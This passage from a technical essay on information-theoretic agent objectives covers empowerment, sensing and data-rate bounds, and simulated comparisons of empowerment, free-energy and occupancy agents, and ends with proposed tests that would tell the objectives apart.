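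The trade-off limits what a particular policy produces, so it doesn't apply to empowerment in the usual sense, which is a maximum over policies. An agent with a working dial has 40 bits of closed-loop empowerment over ten steps even if it never touches the dial. Abel and colleagues acknowledge the distinction between actual and potential influence, and state the trade-off for a single agent in a single environment.

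Every agent in a deterministic environment has zero plasticity, even one that responds to everything it sees, because anyone who knows its past actions can already work out its observations. For the same reason, reacting adds nothing to empowerment in such an environment.

### How much one bit of sensing is worth

Feedback depends on sensing, and Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, set a limit on how much sensing can achieve. Let X be the state of a system before the controller acts, C what the controller knows about it, and ΔH the reduction in the entropy of the state after one action. Then

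$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}}\;\le\;\Delta H_{\text{open}}+I(X;C)$$

where ΔH_open is the largest reduction that the controller could achieve without looking. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, puts this as an exchange rate: one bit gathered buys at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

For instance, suppose an object is in one of 16 cells on a ring, all equally likely, and the controller can only shift it around the ring. Shifting it without sensing its position leaves the uncertainty at 4 bits. A controller that learns which quarter of the ring holds the object gains 2 bits and can use them to move the object into a chosen quarter, which leaves 2 bits of uncertainty. If it learns the exact cell, it can remove all 4 bits. But if the controller has an arm that sweeps the object into cell 1 from any cell, it can remove all 4 bits without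 sensing, so sensing can't reduce the uncertainty any further.

The bound covers a single action. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions a similar result for the physical entropy of a system under repeated feedback. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended the original bound to a wider class of goals, those with convex cost functions.

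The bound concerns removing uncertainty, whereas empowerment measures how much variety an agent can create on purpose. An agent whose arm can sweep the object into any cell it chooses has 4 bits of empowerment even without a sensor. The bound does limit how much reacting can add when the agent can only shift things. On the windy ring, seeing exactly where the wind has put it gives the agent 2 bits of information and raises its control over the final cell from 0 to 2 bits. If it could see only which half of the ring it was on, it would have 1 bit of control.

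Empowerment over the final cell is at most 2 bits minus the uncertainty about that cell that remains once the agent's aim is known. The wind creates 2 bits of uncertainty, and by Touchette and Lloyd's bound, shifting can reduce it by at most the information the agent has observed about the wind.

### A state that doubles each step

The data-rate theorem is another information limit on control. In the early 2000s Nair and Evans, and separately Tatikonda and Mitter, proved versions of it for linear systems whose controller receives its measurements over a digital link. The controller can keep the system stable only if the link carries more than

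$$R=\sum_{|\lambda_i|\ge1}\log_2|\lambda_i|$$

bits per step, where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the dynamics matrix M. Eigenvalues smaller than 1 in size belong to parts of the system that settle down by themselves, and these need no data.

In the simplest unstable example, the state doubles at each step and the agent adds a push:

$$s_{t+1}=2s_t+a_t$$

The only eigenvalue is 2, so R is 1 bit per step. If the controller knows the state to within an interval of width 1, that interval grows to width 2 after one step. One bit can tell the controller which half of the interval the state is in, which brings the width back to 1. With less than one bit per step, the uncertainty grows over time, and with exactly one bit there is no margin for disturbances.

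Empowerment in the same system also involves one bit per step. Suppose the total input energy is 1 and the only noise, with variance 1, is on the final reading. The controllability Gramian is then a single number, and

$$\mathcal E_T=\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{4^T-1}{3}\right)$$

This is 4.21 bits at five steps and 5.21 at six, and each further step adds almost exactly one bit. The best five-step plan puts three-quarters of its energy into the first push, which the system's own dynamics then multiply by 16.

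The data-rate theorem and the empowerment result give the same number because both depend on how fast the system amplifies a difference, which a controlled Lyapunov exponent also measures. In the data-rate theorem, the number is the least information that must flow from the sensor to the controller, and instability makes control harder because the system amplifies the controller's errors. Empowerment measures the most information that can flow from the controller to the state, so instability helps the agent by amplifying the effects of its actions. In their 2017 paper on control capacity, Tiomkin and colleagues call these two questions dual and say that a full study of control under limited communication needs both.

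If the state halves at each step instead of doubling, the controller needs no data to keep it stable, and empowerment levels off at about 0.61 bits, much lower than in the unstable system.

#### Noise at every step

The advantage disappears if every push also has a random error of variance 1. As with the cart, the system amplifies the errors as much as the pushes, so empowerment is 0.50 bits at five steps and at most half a bit at any horizon.

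Reacting helps only a little here, because the agent has too little energy. Even if it could read every state exactly, its control over the state after five steps would be at most 0.66 bits. To cancel an error of typical size 1, it would have to wait until the error had doubled and then use about 4 units of energy, four times what it has for the whole run.

With more energy, feedback is essential. Without it, the accumulated errors have a standard deviation of about 590 after ten steps. An agent that sees the state can push back by 1.5 times the state's value at every step, which holds the standard deviation at about 1.15. This uses an average of 3 units of energy per step, the least that any policy needs to keep the system stable.

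At 3 units per step, the agent's one-step empowerment is ½ log₂(1 + 3), or exactly 1 bit. So to hold the system in place in this example, an agent needs at least one bit per step of control over the next state and more than one bit per step of sensing. This connects empowerment to stabilisation more closely than the growth of empowerment with the horizon does, but it concerns the one-step channel and assumes noise at every step.

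### Which control results carry over

Kalman's test and the Gramian apply to empowerment in linear systems under the conditions already given. If the only noise is on the final reading and only the final state counts, they also apply to an agent that can react along the way. The agent can work out the earlier states from its own actions, so it learns nothing new by observing them.

Touchette and Lloyd's bound carries over only as a limit on how much of the noise an agent can cancel. The data-rate theorem concerns the flow of information into the controller, which ordinary empowerment leaves out by assuming that the agent knows its starting state exactly. In the system that doubles at each step, an error of 0.001 in the starting state grows to about 1,000 after twenty steps. A blind agent would still score about 19 bits of empowerment at that horizon, even though it would not know where the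 system was, because the effects of its pushes grow as fast as its errors.

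## Do the objectives produce different behaviour?

The formulas lead to different choices in worked examples such as the control room and the roulette room. Agents built to pursue these objectives have also behaved differently in the same simulated worlds, but their horizons, planning methods and preferences varied too, so the objectives explain only part of the difference.

### Comparisons in fully visible worlds

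In *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared*, Moreno-Bote and Ramírez-Ruiz tested the three principles in a grid world and on a cart with a pole. The agents could see the full state. The empowerment agent preferred unstable balance points, and minimising free energy sometimes amounted to maximising a reward. Only the occupancy agent consistently behaved in varied ways.

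In 2024 Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues published a longer comparison in the same two kinds of world and described how they built each agent. The grid has four rooms of 5 × 5 cells, with food in a corner of each room. Each step uses one unit of energy, and an agent that runs out dies. In the cart world, the agent dies if the cart reaches the end of its track or the pole tilts more than 36°.

| | Grid | Cart with pole |
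|---|---|---|
| Available actions | up to 9 moves | 5 forces |
| Empowerment horizon | 5 steps | 3 choices, each held for 10 steps (0.6 seconds in all) |
| Free energy horizon | 200 steps | 200 steps (4 seconds) |
| Occupancy horizon | no limit, but mostly the next 100 steps | no limit, but mostly the next 50 steps (1 second) |
| Preferences in the free energy agent | slightly higher for food | equal for all states in which it is alive |

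In the grid, the empowerment agent moved between the middle of a room, from which it could reach many cells, and the food, where it went when its energy was low. The free energy agent settled on a food source, while the occupancy agent explored all four rooms. On the cart, the empowerment and free energy agents both kept the pole near upright, while the occupancy agent swung it from side to side.

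A proof in the paper explains the free energy agent's behaviour. If nothing is random or hidden, ambiguity is zero and the risk of a step depends only on how strongly the agent prefers the state it leads to. The logarithm of that preference then works exactly like a reward. In the grid, even a tiny extra preference for food makes the agent stay at the food, because nothing in G rewards variety. With equal preferences, all actions that keep the agent alive tie, and it can choose among them at random. The collapse onto one cell therefore depends on the preference Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave the agent.

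Adding randomness to a reward-seeking agent does not make it behave like an occupancy agent. In the grid, a reward-seeking agent that took a random action 45% of the time survived as long as the occupancy agent but spent most of its time near one food source. In the cat-and-mouse world, the occupancy mouse ran around an obstacle about equally often in each direction, while a reward-seeking mouse with a similar lifespan ran clockwise in up to 90% of its circuits.

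### Kiefer's criticisms

Kiefer gives two reasons for setting these experiments aside. The agents saw the full state, so the ambiguity term had no effect. Also, β was 0 by default, so the occupancy agent maximised only the entropy of its actions.

The point about β is a weak objection to the three-way comparison. Both worlds were deterministic, so no value of β would have changed the occupancy agent's policy.

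Full visibility is a more serious limitation. Active inference is meant for agents that have to infer hidden facts, but these agents could see the full state of their world. The proof still holds for fully visible, deterministic worlds, but it can't be used to predict what the agent would do elsewhere.

Kiefer's theoretical objection, that a full version of active inference also maximises policy entropy, weakens the conclusions most. On the cart, where all living states were equally preferred, adding policy entropy would turn the free energy agent into an occupancy agent with an extra penalty for dying. It would probably swing the pole too, though more cautiously. The experiments therefore show only that active inference without policy entropy produces predictable behaviour, which the proof had already established.

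### A comparison with hidden food

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) answers the point about visibility. Its agents can check the two food sources only by standing on them. They can store up to 30 units of energy, and each meal adds 15.

The occupancy agent wandered when it had more than about 15 units and headed for food when it had fewer. The active inference agent's behaviour depended on a parameter d, which sets how strongly it favours actions with low G. At d = 0.5 it visited most of the grid and survived for 539 steps on average. At d = 10 it survived for 4,883 steps but spent 99.8% of its time on a single source.

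Mylonas and Moreno-Bote then compared the two agents at d = 0.8, where their lifespans were closest.

| | Occupancy | Active inference, d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between the sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent on a source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from the nearest source | 42% | 22% |

No value of d made the active inference agent travel between the sources as often as the occupancy agent did. This result is better evidence of a difference than the 2024 maps, because the two agents had the same beliefs, discount factor and planning method, and similar lifespans.

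Some of the difference still comes from the design, because the active inference agent's planning left out policy entropy. Risk and ambiguity were also both lowest at the food sources, so the experiment can't show whether the agent stayed there for food or for information.

Kiefer's point about β also matters more here, because the food appears and disappears at random. With β = 1, an occupancy agent that stayed on a food source would gain 0.72 bits of outcome entropy per step. It would gain none while walking between sources, because its position, energy and beliefs all change predictably there. It might therefore spend more time near food than the agent in the experiment, which had β = 0.

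The ranking also depends on the measure. Trips and the spread of visits are close to what an occupancy agent pursues, so they favour it. Measured by survival, the active inference agent with d = 10 would rank first.

### Groups that might tune themselves

Many natural groups, such as flocks of birds and networks of neurons, seem to operate near a critical point, the boundary between order and disorder, where a small disturbance can spread through the whole system. In *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, Chen and Prokopenko compare objectives to see which would lead a group to such a point.

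They use the Ising model, a standard model of a magnet, on a grid of 50 × 50 sites. Each site has a spin that points up or down, and the coupling strength J sets how strongly neighbouring spins tend to align. For an infinite grid, the critical point is at J ≈ 0.44. Chen and Prokopenko treat each site as an agent that senses how well it is aligned with its four neighbours and either flips its spin or keeps it. They ran 100 simulations of 20 million steps for each value of J and calculated four measures:

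| Measure | Where it is highest |
|---|---|
| One-step predictive information | near the critical point under one flipping rule, at very weak coupling under another |
| One-step empowerment | strong coupling, with nearly all spins aligned |
| Negative free energy, without preferences | strong coupling |
| Thermodynamic efficiency | near the critical point |

A site's empowerment is 1 bit unless its neighbours are evenly split between up and down, in which case flipping makes no difference to what the site senses and its empowerment is zero. Without coupling, an even split occurs 6 times in 16, so average empowerment is 0.63 bits. With strong coupling, nearly all neighbours agree, so average empowerment approaches 1 bit.

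Predictive information behaves in almost the opposite way. With strong coupling, a site's reading hardly ever changes, so there is almost nothing to predict. With very weak coupling, almost every selected site flips under the Metropolis rule, so its next reading is the reverse of its present one. The readings are both varied and predictable, and predictive information is about 2.03 bits. Under the Glauber rule, a weakly coupled site flips only half the time, which lowers the value to about 1.41 bits. Empowerment is the same under both rules because it depends on what a flip would do, not on how often the site flips.

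Free energy here consists only of ambiguity, the uncertainty about a site's reading when the average spin of the whole grid is known. It favours strong coupling because the readings are then predictable. Empowerment also favours strong coupling, but because a flip would then be noticeable, even though the spins almost never flip.

Thermodynamic efficiency is the reduction in the grid's entropy from a small increase in J, divided by the work the increase requires. In the simulations it peaked slightly above the critical point, and the peak moved closer to that point in larger grids. Chen and Prokopenko propose a "principle of super-efficiency", under which groups organise themselves to maximise this ratio.

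In these simulations, however, J stayed fixed during each run, so no group tuned itself. The results only show where each measure would lead a group that could adjust its coupling. The efficiency peak is also uncertain. When coupling is strong, the entropy reduction and the work are both tiny, but their ratio is not. Standard formulas for the Ising model give an efficiency at J = 2 about twice as high as at the critical point of a 50 × 50 grid. Spins flip so rarely at J = 2 that a simulation has very little data for estimating the ratio, which may be why the published curves peak only near the critical point.

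### Why pole balancing cannot decide the matter

In demonstrations, causal entropic forces, empowerment and several related objectives all bring a pole or pendulum upright. These demonstrations are weak evidence for any one theory because several properties are highest in the upright position.

Gravity is the common cause. As with the pendulum, it amplifies the effect of each push near the top, which makes empowerment high. It also makes random kicks spread the pole's later positions more widely. Causal entropic forces are supposed to favour this variety, although Kappen argues that the original formula does not measure it.

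If the agent dies when the pole tilts too far, the upright position is also the farthest from death. An agent rewarded for survival then keeps the pole up, and so does a free energy agent that prefers all living states equally. In the 2024 comparison, the reward, free energy and empowerment agents all stayed near upright, and only the occupancy agent behaved differently.

Small changes to the task would pull these properties apart:

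- If falling were harmless, a free energy agent with equal preferences would have no reason to raise the pole. An empowerment-seeking agent still would, as in the pendulum experiments without a fatal angle.
- If a clamp caught the pole at the top and held it there, upright would be perfectly safe, but pushes would move only the cart. An agent that valued survival would accept the clamp, and one that sought empowerment over the pole would avoid it.
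- If random gusts blew only near the top, the pole's possible paths there would become more varied and the agent's control over them would decrease.

### Tests that would separate the objectives

The simplest tests are choices between two rooms that the agent can't leave again. One is always the control room, where each of four actions leads to its own cell. The other can be any of these:

- The roulette room offers noise without control.
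- The carousel offers predictability without control. It carries the agent around a ring of 16 cells, one cell per step, whatever it does.
- The button room has 16 buttons but only two cells. Half the buttons lead to each cell, so many actions have the same effect.
- The coin room is a second control room with a hidden fact. On entering, the agent sees the result of a coin toss, which has no effect on anything and is then covered.
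- The vault sets a preference against keeping options open. It has one cell, where the only action is to stay, and that cell receives 90% of the agent's total preference.

In the other tests the agent prefers all observations equally. The objectives then lead to these choices:

| Alternative to the control room | Empowerment | Best one-step predictive information | Occupancy, β = 0 | Occupancy, β = 1 | Expected free energy |
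|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roulette | control | control | either | roulette | roulette |
| Carousel | control | carousel | either | either | either |
| Buttons | control | control | buttons | buttons | either |
| Coin | either | either | either | coin | coin |
| Vault | control | control | control | control | vault |

Each column is different, so the five tests together distinguish all five objectives. An agent that seeks path entropy while acting at random makes the same choices as an agent that seeks empowerment except in the first row, so the two differ only in how they respond to noise. In the coin test, the occupancy objective with β = 1 favours the coin because its belief-based version counts the agent's beliefs as part of its state, and seeing the coin changes those beliefs unpredictably.

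Adding policy entropy to expected free energy changes the result only in the button test, where the agent then prefers the button room by 2 bits. The agent still enters the vault, because it prefers the vault cell at least 36 times as much as each cell in the control room. This ratio now has to exceed 4, instead of 1 without policy entropy.

The hidden-food experiment would also be more informative if the agent could check a food source only from a lookout cell some distance away. For a well-fed active inference agent, ambiguity would be 1 bit lower at the lookout than elsewhere, while risk would be up to 0.72 bits lower on the source. The time it spent in each place would show which term had more influence on its behaviour. An empowerment or occupancy agent would use the lookout only if knowing about the food affected its future options.

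For agents with a known formula, the table follows from arithmetic, and simulations would add little. The tests would be more useful for animals, or for trained systems whose objective is unknown. One choice would rarely be enough to identify the objective, because active inference can explain a preference for the control room by assuming that the animal likes those cells more. An experimenter could vary the size of the roulette wheel while keeping each cell as attractive as before. If an animal valued each control cell 20 times as much as each roulette cell, expected free energy predicts that it would switch to the roulette room once the wheel had more than 20 cells, whereas an animal that sought only empowerment would never switch.
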